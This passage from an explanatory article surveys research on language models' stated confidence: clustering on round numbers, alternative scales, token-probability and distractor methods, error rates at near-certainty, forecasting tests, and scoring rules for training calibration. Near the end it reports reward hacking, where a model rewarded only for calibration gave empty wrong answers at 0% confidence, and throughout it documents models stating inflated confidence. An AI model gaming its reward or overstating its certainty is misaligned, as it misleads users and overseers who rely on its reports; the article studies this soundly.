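Other researchers have found the same clustering in other models and tasks. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, an Amazon study, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B label 872 film-review texts as positive or negative. The model used only eight confidence values (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98), and more than half of its reports were exactly 95. On three other labelling tasks it used 11 or 12 values. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's five most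 common values covered 96 percent of its reports on average, and 90 percent when it reasoned first. The most extreme case comes from *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), where Gemma 4 31B reported a confidence of exactly 100 on over 98 percent of the questions in a harder version of MMLU.

When a model's stated confidence clusters on a few values, anyone who wants to accept its confident answers and send the rest to a person has few cut-offs to choose from. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that discarding the least confident 23.6 percent of film-review labels left the rest 97.9 percent accurate. Reaching 98 percent would have meant discarding 39.7 percent, because there was no cut-off in between.

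A model that states high confidence may also not act on it when wrong answers are penalized. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested five Qwen2.5 models, which gave a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 reports. It also let the models choose between answering, for 1 point if right and minus 2 if wrong, and passing, for 0. Answering has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds. Yet when a model had reported at least 90 percent confidence on a question, it passed 26.8 percent of the time. These models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones may be more consistent.

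### Changing the scale

If habit causes the clustering, an unfamiliar scale might weaken it. Dai and Wang tried scales running from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and compared them using meta-d′, which measures how well a model's confidence figures separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Unlike calibration error, meta-d′ is meant to ignore whether the figures are all too high. Dividing it by d′, which measures how good the model is at the task itself, gives an efficiency ratio. A ratio of 1 means the confidence figures are as informative as the model's task performance would lead one to expect, and a ratio of 0 means they don't help identify which answers are wrong.

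All six models did best on the 0 to 20 scale, as did an older Llama model added as a check. The ratio rose from 0.92 on the usual scale to 0.95 for GPT-5.2, and from 0.62 to 0.68 for Qwen3-30B. Nearly every model did worst on the 0 to 5 scale. The 0 to 20 scale kept its advantage under more random sampling and two changes of prompt, though those checks covered only one or two models. It probably helps because it has fewer familiar round numbers to fall back on. In the two models with visible token probabilities, the share held by multiples of five dropped to a little over two-thirds.

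The gains are real but small, between 0.03 and 0.08, and psychologists designed meta-d′ for choices between two options, while most of these questions were not of that kind. A bigger problem for extreme probabilities is that the researchers set the cutoff between high and low confidence at 90 percent, or alternatively at 95, so a scale got no credit for separating 99 percent from 99.9. The winning scale cannot express 99 percent, because the step below its top is 19 out of 20, or 95 percent.

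Models rarely use the bottom of the scale, but removing it does not make them spread their reports over what remains. On a scale from 60 to 100, every model's reports stayed bunched near the ceiling. The middle 90 percent of Qwen3-30B's reports covered 3.1 percent of the range, little more than one point. The efficiency ratio fell for every model, to 0.69 for GPT-5.2. Some of that fall may come from the method. The researchers converted each report so that 60 counted as 0 and 100 as 1, which turns a 95 into 0.875, below both of their cut-offs. A model that kept writing 95 to mean "95 percent" would score worse even if its figures separated right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

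Models also favour round values on scales with unusual limits. On a scale from 0 to 73, only a fifth of the available numbers are multiples of five, but GPT-5.2 chose one 76.8 percent of the time, compared with 94.2 percent on the standard scale. On a scale from 3 to 38, the share was still between 58 and 68 percent across the six models, though Qwen3-30B ignored the limits in 21.2 percent of its replies. Prompting models to avoid round numbers may not help much either. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models from 2024 a prompt meant to counter the bias towards round numbers. Accuracy over 100 forecasting questions got slightly worse, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

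A shorter scale makes answers less accurate when the question is about an event whose probability can be calculated. Suppose 1 percent of items are faulty, and a test flags 90 percent of faulty items and 10 percent of sound ones. By Bayes' rule, a flagged item has an 8.33 percent chance of being faulty, but the nearest value on a 0 to 20 scale is 10 percent. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models similar problems with calculable answers and found that smaller response scales increased their errors. The 0 to 20 scale may suit a model's rough confidence in its own answer, but it is a poor choice for stating the risk of a drug reaction.

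### Getting a finer number from the same model

When a model writes "95", it has already computed a probability for each of the ten digits it could have put in each place. Merdjanovska and colleagues use those discarded probabilities. Their formula takes the average digit in each place:

$$\text{confidence} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(\text{tens digit} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(\text{units digit} = d)$$

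Suppose the model gives the tens digit a 90 percent chance of being 9 and a 10 percent chance of being 8. The first sum is then 89. If the units digit is 5 with probability 0.7, 8 with probability 0.2 and 0 with probability 0.1, the second sum is 5.1, and the two add up to a confidence of 94.1 percent. Another answer for which the model also wrote "95" might score 92.6 or 95.8.

On the film reviews, this method increased the number of distinct confidence values from eight to 630, so it ranked answers more finely. To reach 98 percent accuracy, a user had to discard 28.1 percent of the labels instead of 39.7 percent. The method needs no extra calls to the model. Across four tasks, however, the weighted values were about as overconfident as before, with an expected calibration error of 0.234 compared with 0.235.

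The formula also wrongly treats the two digits as independent. If a model is equally likely to write 89 or 90, the correct average is 89.5. But if it happens to write 90, the recorded probabilities are split evenly between 8 and 9 for the tens digit, while the units digit is a certain 0, so the formula gives 85. The researchers accept this because the tens digit matters most, which is reasonable for sorting film reviews. Near certainty, though, an error of a few points is much larger than the differences that matter. The formula also cannot exceed 99, because it has no place for a third digit.

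Reading the probability of every complete value avoids the independence problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) does this for each percentage from 0 to 100, and a forecasting system in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) also weights the candidate values by their token probabilities. All these methods require access to token probabilities, which many commercial providers don't give. Token probabilities also only measure how likely the model is to write a value such as "95", so averaging over them cannot reveal a difference between 99.9 and 99.999 percent if the model has almost no chance of writing either.

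*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) presents another approach, DiNCo, which compares a model's answer with alternatives the model generates. DiNCo is based on the observation that models tend to accept any claim they are shown when they have little information about the subject. A model with no information about Kang Ji-hwan might give 60 percent confidence to his having been born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60 percent to 1990. He cannot have been born in both years, so at least one figure is too high.

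DiNCo has the model generate several rival answers and rate each one in a separate conversation, so that it cannot adjust the ratings to total 100 percent. A second, smaller model checks which rivals contradict the original answer and which repeat one another, and gives the redundant ones less weight. If the ratings add up to more than 100 percent, DiNCo divides the original rating by the total. With only the two birth years, 60 percent becomes 60/120, or 50 percent. DiNCo then averages this figure with the share of new attempts at the question that produce the same answer.

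On a set of difficult factual questions, simply asking GPT-4.1 whether its answers were right gave an expected calibration error of 0.547. DiNCo, with five rivals and five fresh attempts, cut this to 0.089. It also reduced clustering: in a test with Qwen3-8B on trivia questions, the share of pairs of answers with different confidence values rose from 67 percent to 99.8 percent. Repeating each question 100 times and counting agreement reached 83.2 percent. Most of these experiments took the model's confidence from the probability it gave to the word "Yes" when asked whether an answer was right. A version for GPT-4.1 that used only written percentages had a higher error, 0.161, and was much worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

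DiNCo helps most when a model is far too confident. It is less suited to distinguishing degrees of near certainty, because the division can only lower a rating and the result depends on tiny ratings for the rivals. Whole percentages are too coarse to express those ratings precisely, just as they are near 100. If a model rates its answer at 100 and each of five distinct rivals at 0, the normalised confidence is 100 percent. If it rates each rival at 1 instead, the normalised confidence drops to about 95 percent.

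### What whole percentages cannot express

Even a model that reported its confidence accurately to the nearest whole percent would write 100 whether its chance of error was 1 in 200 or 1 in a million. Over a million answers, the first rate would produce 5,000 errors and the second would produce one. The two rates are 3.7 units apart in base-10 log-odds, almost as far as 1 percent is from 99 percent (4 units). The same problem occurs near zero, where the chance of a severe drug reaction that affects 1 patient in 10,000 would be reported as 0 percent. Rounding therefore produces the probabilities of 0 and 1 that Cromwell's rule warns against.

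| Scale | Highest value below the top | Chance of error that rounds to "certain" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 80% | 1 in 10 or less |
| 0 to 10 | 90% | 1 in 20 or less |
| 0 to 20 | 95% | 1 in 40 or less |
| 0 to 100, whole numbers | 99% | 1 in 200 or less |
| 0 to 100, one decimal place | 99.9% | 1 in 2,000 or less |

Forbidding the model to write 100 doesn't solve this. It would then have to write 99 even when the chance of error is 1 in a million, overstating that chance by a factor of 10,000.

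The simplest remedy is to allow decimals, which current models do use when estimating the probability of events. In a prompt that allowed decimals, Jhang asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol how likely it was that Tomasz, a keen hiker who records every bird he sees, drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. The model wrote 2% when asked for one figure, and 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5% when asked for five estimates with weights. This is a single example, and four of the five numbers are whole, but it shows that a model can go below 1% when the format permits.

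The evidence on decimals is less encouraging for a model's confidence in its own answers. Dai and Wang found in a pilot without the whole-number rule that only about 8 percent of replies contained a decimal or a range such as "85–90". *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that asking for a bare decimal such as "0.95", instead of a choice among labelled bands, generally made calibration worse. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) compared percentages with decimals from 0 to 1, letters and words, and *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) compared the ranges 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. Like ECE, such overall comparisons would barely reflect whether a model can distinguish 99 percent from 99.99 percent.

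Odds and "1 in N" would suit extreme probabilities better than percentages do, because they have no ceiling. "Wrong about 1 time in 200" and "wrong about 1 time in a million" are equally easy to write. Models would probably still favour round values such as 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, but the rounding would do less harm. Rounding to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale changes a value by a factor of about three at most, whereas rounding to 100 percent can hide any error rate below 1 in 200. Log-odds would have the same advantage, though few readers would understand them without a conversion.

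Nobody seems to have published a test in which models state confidence in their own answers as odds, log-odds or "1 in N". Such a test would need about 30,000 error-free answers to support a claimed error rate of 1 in 10,000. These formats also might not help, since a model that now writes "100" out of habit might write "1 in a million" as readily.

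## How often models are wrong when they claim near certainty

In most published tests, models that report near certainty are wrong far more often than their stated confidence implies. Error rates of 15 to 20 percent are common among answers given with 95 to 100 percent confidence. On easy questions and in forecasts, some models give probabilities that are not extreme enough. None of these tests has enough reliable answers to confirm a claim of 99.9 percent certainty.

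### What a test must show

The 3/n rule of thumb, applied earlier to the Shuttle's flight record, comes from a short calculation. Suppose a model rates n answers at 99.9 percent and gets all of them right. If its true error rate is p and its errors are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

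For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. An error-free test therefore needs about 3,000 answers to support a model's claim of 99.9 percent certainty. A test with a few errors can still support that claim, but only if it includes more answers.

| Errors found | Upper limit on the error rate | Answers needed to support 99.9% |
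|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 |

Refuting a model's claim of "99.9%" certainty takes far fewer answers than confirming it. If the figure were accurate, only about one in 200 tests of 100 answers each would contain two or more errors.

The answer key also has to be more reliable than the model. For *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, then checked every answer that the key marked wrong. One model correctly answered that the tennis player Jimmy Connors won eight Grand Slam titles, but the key listed ten. Correcting such mistakes and dropping one disputed question raised accuracy from 86 to 90.9 percent for DeepSeek and from 88 to 91.9 percent for Sonnet. The researchers didn't recheck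 answers marked right, so the corrected figures may be slightly too high. If a key is wrong on 1 question in 100, even a flawless model will appear to make ten times as many errors as 99.9% confidence implies.

A low ECE cannot replace such a test, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) also warns. A model that gave every answer 99.9 percent confidence and got 98 percent right would have an ECE of only 0.019, but it would make twenty times as many errors as its stated confidence implies.

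Comparing the actual number of errors with the expected number works better, and the answers don't all need the same rating. The tester can set a cut-off in advance, such as 99 percent, and add up the stated chances of error for answers above it to get the expected number. For answers rated at exactly 100 percent, the expected number is zero, so one genuine error refutes the claim of certainty.

### Answers rated 95 to 100

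The models that Dai and Wang tested do badly by this standard. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79 percent of the answers it rated 100, which means it made roughly 450 errors where a rating of 100 implies none. GPT-5.2 was right on 85 percent of the questions it rated 95, so its error rate was three times the 5 percent its rating implied. The true gaps may be smaller, because the study's accuracy figures are oddly low.

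*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested newer models on 41 questions like those a junior financial analyst might get, asking each question three times. The models received only the relevant documents in one condition and had to find them in a full folder in the other. The table covers answers with a stated confidence of 90 to 100 and compares the errors expected at that confidence with the errors the grader found.

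| Model | Documents | Answers | Average confidence | Errors implied | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Relevant only | 123 | 98.5 | 1.8 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full folder | 118 | 98.4 | 1.9 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Relevant only | 97 | 94.5 | 5.3 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Full folder | 81 | 93.5 | 5.3 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol made more than eleven times as many errors as its stated confidence implied, while Fable 5's stated confidence was close to accurate when it was given only the relevant documents. Fable 5 did worse at slightly lower confidence, getting 7 of 20 answers wrong when its stated confidence averaged 86.

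However, the grader was too strict and could, for example, reject "$8.4M" when the answer key had "$8.4 million". A more lenient version changed 46 answers from wrong to right across the study's twelve runs, or about four per run. An adjustment of that size would still leave GPT-5.6 Sol with far more wrong answers than its implied total. The repeated questions also weaken the evidence, because three attempts at one question are not independent trials.

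GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence also hardly changed with the difficulty of the task. On a simpler quiz about reading charts, its stated confidence averaged 97.9 and it was right 97.1 percent of the time. On the analyst questions, its stated confidence averaged 98.5, but it was right 82.9 percent of the time even when it was given only the relevant documents, so its error rate was nearly six times as high. Someone who had tested it only on charts would have concluded that a stated confidence of 98 was reliable.

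The gap between stated confidence and accuracy is larger for unfamiliar subjects and small models. *MSQA* (2026) tested models on questions rooted in different languages and cultures. Most models were right only 20 to 50 percent of the time when they reported over 90 percent confidence. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a language model that runs on users' own devices. The model's average stated confidence was about 99, but it gave wrong answers with a confidence of at least 80 to 67.9 percent of 2,900 factual questions. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so adjusting the numbers could not have made them useful.

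*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to fill gaps in proofs and rate their confidence. Most models were worst calibrated at the two highest confidence levels, but GPT-5.2's accuracy at the top level was within 0.8 percentage points of its confidence. That is good enough for many uses, but for a claim of 99 percent, a 0.8-point shortfall would nearly double the error rate, from 1 percent to 1.8 percent.

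### Hard questions and easy ones

Whether a model is overconfident depends heavily on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88 percent and their average accuracy was 79 percent, but they were underconfident on the easier science and reading questions.

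The researchers built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the subject fixed. They told a model a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, then asked it to guess the age at death and give the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability that each guess falls within the stated range, so the researchers could check each of the model's probabilities individually, without averaging over thousands of answers.

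On the hardest questions, those with a 1-year margin, the models' stated chance of success averaged 34.2 percent, when the true figure was 9.6 percent. On the easiest, those with a 20-year margin, it averaged 80.5 percent, when the true figure was 92.0 percent. The models therefore overstated their chance of success more than threefold on the hardest questions, and their chance of failure more than twofold on the easiest. Models that reasoned at length before answering were much better calibrated, with an average expected calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others. These models date from 2025 or earlier.

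*Beyond Confidence* (2026) tested twelve models and found that all of them were overconfident on hard tasks, with confidence exceeding accuracy by 20 to 63 points. On standard tasks, the gap ranged from 2.5 points of underconfidence, for Claude, to 41 points of overconfidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) found that five small open models were overconfident by 60 to 78 points on difficult ten-option questions but had no consistent bias on easier tests.

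Michael and colleagues favour the simple explanation that stated confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so responds too little to difficulty. This noise can make a model both underconfident on easy questions and badly overconfident when it states its highest confidence levels. Suppose a model has a 99.9 percent chance of being right on each of 1,000 easy questions and a 90 percent chance on each of 9,000 harder ones. It usually states the correct figure, but writes "90" for a tenth of the easy questions and "99.9" for a twentieth of the harder ones.

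| Answers rated 99.9% | Number | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 900 | 0.9 |
| Harder questions | 450 | 45 |
| Total | 1,350 | about 46 |

At its stated confidence, the model should make 1.35 errors in 1,350 answers, but it makes 34 times as many. On the easy questions, its average confidence is 98.9 percent, which is one percentage point too low. Raising or lowering all its confidence figures would fix one of these faults and worsen the other. The model has to get better at telling easy questions from harder ones, because even a few harder questions in the wrong group are enough to make a claim of near certainty false.

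Some recent models are underconfident more generally. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 stated less confidence than its accuracy justified on all four types of question, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial reasoning and the exact wording of books. One type of question covered facts that were meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On these, the better models usually stated 25 percent confidence, the chance of a blind guess among four options, but were right much more often than that, perhaps because the options hinted at the answer.

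*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on matching three texts to authors of different ages, and found both underconfidence and overconfidence. Claude Fable 5 was right 94 percent of the time, but its average confidence was only 67 percent. Three other models did about as well as guessing, but their average confidence was 73 to 88 percent. A user who compared only the stated confidence would have trusted those three models over Claude Fable 5.

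There is less evidence about the newest models. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to name the person who had written a text. When it stated a confidence of 25 percent or more, it was right 87 percent of the time. That makes its confidence useful, but the figure combines all answers given with 25 to 100 percent confidence, so we can't tell from it how often the model would be right when it stated 99 percent.

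### The model's own answers

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested six open models on multiple-choice questions, showing them each of the four options in turn, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared to be their own, by an average of 18 percentage points when they wrote a percentage and 27 when they chose a phrase such as "very high".

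For written percentages, the effect was 35 points in Qwen3 30B but only 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B. The experiment may exaggerate what happens in ordinary use, because three of the four options were wrong and the models would seldom have chosen them unprompted. Developers can put the model's answer into a user message before asking for a rating, which reduced overconfidence without retraining.

Rewording the question also changes the confidence a model states. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked the model for its confidence again in equivalent words, or asked for its chance of being wrong and subtracted that from 100 percent. The ratings moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. Shifts of that size may be tolerable around 70 percent, but they are several times the gap between 99 and 100 percent.

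### Forecasts of events

Forecasting questions test models on events whose outcomes they cannot have memorised. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a benchmark of questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Five models forecast 300 events that were settled in October and November 2025. When the models reported more than 90 percent confidence, their error rates ranged from 14.7 percent (DeepSeek-V3.2) to 32.4 percent (Qwen3-235B).

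Nel's most striking result, that GPT-5.2 was by far the worst calibrated, is probably a mistake. Nel asked the models for the probability that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50 percent only once in 300 questions, although 60 percent of the events didn't happen and it predicted about 65 percent of outcomes correctly. It was evidently giving its confidence in its own answer, whether "yes" or "no", so a confident and correct "no" was scored as a confident and wrong "yes". Researchers as well as users can therefore be misled by confusing an event's probability with confidence in an answer.

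The choice of score can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose two models forecast next month's cases of a disease, and both give a 90 percent chance of more than 1,000. If 1,200 occur, a score for that yes-or-no question gives them equal marks. But if one model also gave a 10 percent chance of more than 5,000 cases and the other gave a 10 percent chance of more than 5 million, only a score that covers the whole range of outcomes will penalise the second.

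*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found such a reversal in forecasts about a simulated strategy game. On yes-or-no questions, more capable models did better, with a correlation of 0.45 between capability and performance. When the score covered the whole range, the correlation at the longest horizon was −0.42. The reversal also appeared when the researchers derived both scores from the same forecasts. They traced it to quantities that grow faster and faster and then collapse, such as cases in an epidemic. In one forecast of Brazilian inflation, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise prices but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

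A newer study by an overlapping team, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), makes the reversal look less general. It found that more capable models did better on the whole range in the same game, and that models tended to set their upper estimates too low. At the longest horizon, 56 percent of outcomes exceeded the level that models had given only a 25 percent chance of being exceeded. Upper estimates that are usually too low but occasionally millions of times too high would fit both sets of results, so the reversal is better evidence about scores than about capable models.

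Forecasting models can also reach a strong conclusion and then report a milder probability. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system, says that models often give about 60 percent to an event whose true probability is about 85 percent. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that models rarely gave extreme forecasts, even when the prompt included market prices close to certainty. But that comparison covered only events that happened, so it makes caution look worse than it is by leaving out every event that the market priced as nearly certain and that didn't happen.

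AIA Forecaster uses Platt scaling to correct forecasts that are too close to 50 percent. This statistical adjustment can push probabilities away from 50 percent by multiplying their log-odds. With a multiplier of √3, 60 percent becomes 67 percent, but 99 percent becomes 99.97 percent, which cuts the stated chance of error from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,900 without any new evidence. A correction that helps one system can also make another's forecasts worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tried this multiplier on its own system's forecasts, and their average squared error rose slightly, from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

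Low probabilities are harder to test because the events seldom happen. To address this, Lee and colleagues used Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity. They paused 15 simulated cities at two points each, gave 24 models a written report on each city, and ran it forward 1,000 times with different random events. They treated the share of runs in which an event happened as its true probability. For 940 questions about events with a probability of 5 percent or less, the true average was 1.5 percent. The models' average forecasts ranged from 5 to 30 percent, so every model overestimated the average probability, by a factor of 3 to 20. More capable models overestimated it less.

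Part of this gap would appear even with a well-calibrated forecaster. The researchers selected questions whose true probability was low, but the models saw only a summary of each city and couldn't always tell which dangers were remote. A sensible forecaster would give many dangers a moderate probability and look too pessimistic about the ones that turned out to be rare. An average forecast of 30 percent still seems hard to excuse, though the researchers used the lowest reasoning setting available for most models, which may have hurt their forecasts. A direct test of calibration would collect all the forecasts of 1 percent and count how often those events happened.

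Another 826 questions concerned events that never happened in 1,000 runs, and the researchers left them out of the rare-event score. By the rule of three, such an event could still have a probability of up to 0.3 percent. Checking whether a model can distinguish a probability of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000 would take tens of thousands of runs per city, which is feasible because the game can simulate ten years in about a tenth of a second.

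## Scoring and training models on extreme probabilities

Developers can train a model to state better probabilities by scoring each one against the outcome. Under the usual scoring rules, a model gets its best expected score by reporting its actual estimate, but the rules differ greatly in how they penalize errors near 0 and 1. Published training methods have sharply reduced average calibration error, but none of the papers describing them reports whether the trained model can distinguish 99 percent from 99.9 percent.

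### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Suppose a model outputs probability q for an event. The Brier score is the squared error, which is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. The logarithmic score, measured in nats, is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. Lower values are better for both scores.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the probability is p gets the best expected score by stating p. For the Brier score, this takes one line of algebra:

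$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on q, and (q − p)² is smallest when q = p. For the logarithmic score, the expected value is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope is zero only at q = p, and the curve bends upward everywhere, so that point is the minimum. The extra cost of stating q instead of p is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Both rules give honest reports the best expected score, but they penalize wrong figures by different amounts. The table shows the expected extra penalty when the true probability is 0.1 percent.

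| Stated probability | Extra cost, Brier | Extra cost, logarithmic (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 0.1% (the truth) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.0000008 | 0.0014 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 0.0059 |
| 0 | 0.000001 | infinite |

Under the Brier score, if an event has a true probability of 0.1 percent, stating 1 percent adds 81 times as much to the expected penalty as stating 0. A model that can write only whole percentages should therefore write 0, and a model that can write decimals gains almost nothing by writing 0.1 percent instead. Stating 60 percent for a single event whose true probability is 50 percent adds 0.01 to the expected penalty. Writing 0 for 10,000 separate events with a probability of 0.1 percent each adds the same amount in total, although about ten of those events will happen. Training on the Brier score therefore improves middling probabilities much more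 than extreme ones.

The logarithmic score enforces Cromwell's rule, because a single event that happens after the model gave it a probability of 0 permanently ruins the model's average score. Among nonzero probabilities, however, it can penalize a large understatement of risk less than a much smaller overstatement. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, stating 1 in a million has a slightly lower expected penalty than stating 1 percent, although the first figure is wrong by a factor of 1,000 and the second by a factor of 10. Rare events also give a model few chances to learn. Among 500 independent events that each have a probability of 0.1 percent, there is a 61 percent chance that none will happen, and a model that gave them all 0 would then get a perfect score under either scoring rule.

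The logarithmic score's infinite penalties are impractical in training, so developers usually clip it. With clipping at 1 and 99 percent, the software scores any lower figure as 1 percent and any higher one as 99 percent, which limits the penalty to 4.6 nats. But answers of 0, 0.1 and 1 percent then earn the same score, so training gives the model no incentive to distinguish them or to avoid claiming certainty. The true probability still earns the best expected score, but other answers can tie with it. Clipping at 1 in a million would limit the penalty to 13.8 nats and still score 0, 0.1 and 1 percent differently.

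### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Many reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's attempts at a problem and makes the kinds that score well more likely. The standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a wrong answer gets the same reward as an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 1 percent chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.01, while "I don't know" gets 0. Sounding sure of the guess doesn't lower its reward.

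They trained Qwen2.5-7B in this way on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several passages. The model got 63 percent of the test questions right but nearly always stated confidence between 90 and 100 percent, for an ECE of 0.37. On six other sets of questions, its ECE averaged 0.46, up from 0.40 before training. It looked well calibrated on one of them, CommonsenseQA, but only because it happened to get about 90 percent of those questions right.

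Rewarding a model for declining to answer improves its calibration only a little. If a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0.5 and a wrong answer earns 0, the model should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds 50 percent. This teaches it only whether that chance is above or below 50 percent, and the expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA fell only to 0.31. Teaching a model to recognise 99.9 percent in this way would require a reward of 0.999 for declining.

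Training on human preferences may also encourage confident wording. A "reward model" learns to predict which replies people prefer, and the chat model learns to produce replies that the reward model rates highly. Leng and colleagues found that standard reward models give higher ratings to replies that state high confidence, according to *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025). Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections, but neither made much difference when Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested them on trivia questions. The ECE was 0.33 with one and 0.36 with the other, against 0.35 for an ordinary model. Even so, *Just Ask for Calibration*, the 2023 paper on prompting, found that preference-trained models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

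### Training the stated number

The most direct approach is to apply a proper score to the number the model writes. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) do this in *ConfTuner*. The model answers a question, and the software then reads the probability it gives to writing each whole number from 0 to 100 as its confidence. If wᵢ is the probability of writing i, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the training loss is

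$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

This loss is the Brier score the model would get on average if it wrote its confidence many times. Suppose it has a 60 percent chance of writing "99" and a 40 percent chance of writing "90". The loss is then 0.004 if the answer is right and 0.912 if it is wrong. Over many questions, the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the whole number nearest its true chance of being right, such as 67 for a chance of 66.7 percent. Merdjanovska and colleagues' method gets finer figures by averaging over the digits a model might have written, so it would have nothing to recover from a perfectly trained model.

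Li and colleagues used only 2,000 HotpotQA questions with one answer each, and training took four minutes on four graphics processors. The expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA fell from 0.480 to 0.041 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.677 to 0.103 for Ministral 8B, but only from 0.631 to 0.421 for Qwen2.5 7B. Llama's average ECE across five sets of questions fell from 0.277 to 0.108. Li and colleagues also trained the same Llama model to rate GPT-4o's answers, and its average ECE was 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own ratings.

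Bani-Harouni and colleagues use reinforcement learning with a logarithmic reward, which they compare to a betting game in which a confident answer is a large bet. Llama 3 8B answers a trivia question and then, with that answer fixed, rates its confidence from 0 to 10. The rating is treated as a probability that the answer is right. The reward depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result, right or wrong, clipped at 0.1 and 99.9 percent. Training took seven days on one graphics processor and cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.346 to 0.023 without changing accuracy. AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one, rose from 0.59 to 0.86. Without further training, the ECE also fell from 0.448 to 0.115 on medical exam questions, but it barely changed on CommonsenseQA.

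Damani and colleagues train the answer and the confidence together. Their reward is 1 point for a right answer minus the Brier score of the stated confidence:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 |

A model that honestly reports its probability p of being right receives an average reward of p², so an answer more likely to be right always gets a higher average reward. On HotpotQA, training with this reward gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the standard reward, and accuracy fell only from 63.0 to 62.1 percent. On maths problems, the ECE was 0.10 instead of 0.26. On unfamiliar question sets, it still averaged 0.21, which is too high for anyone to rely on the model's stated probabilities.

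The 1 point for a right answer is essential. When Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration alone, the model learned to get perfect calibration by giving empty or trivial answers, all of them wrong, with 0 percent confidence.

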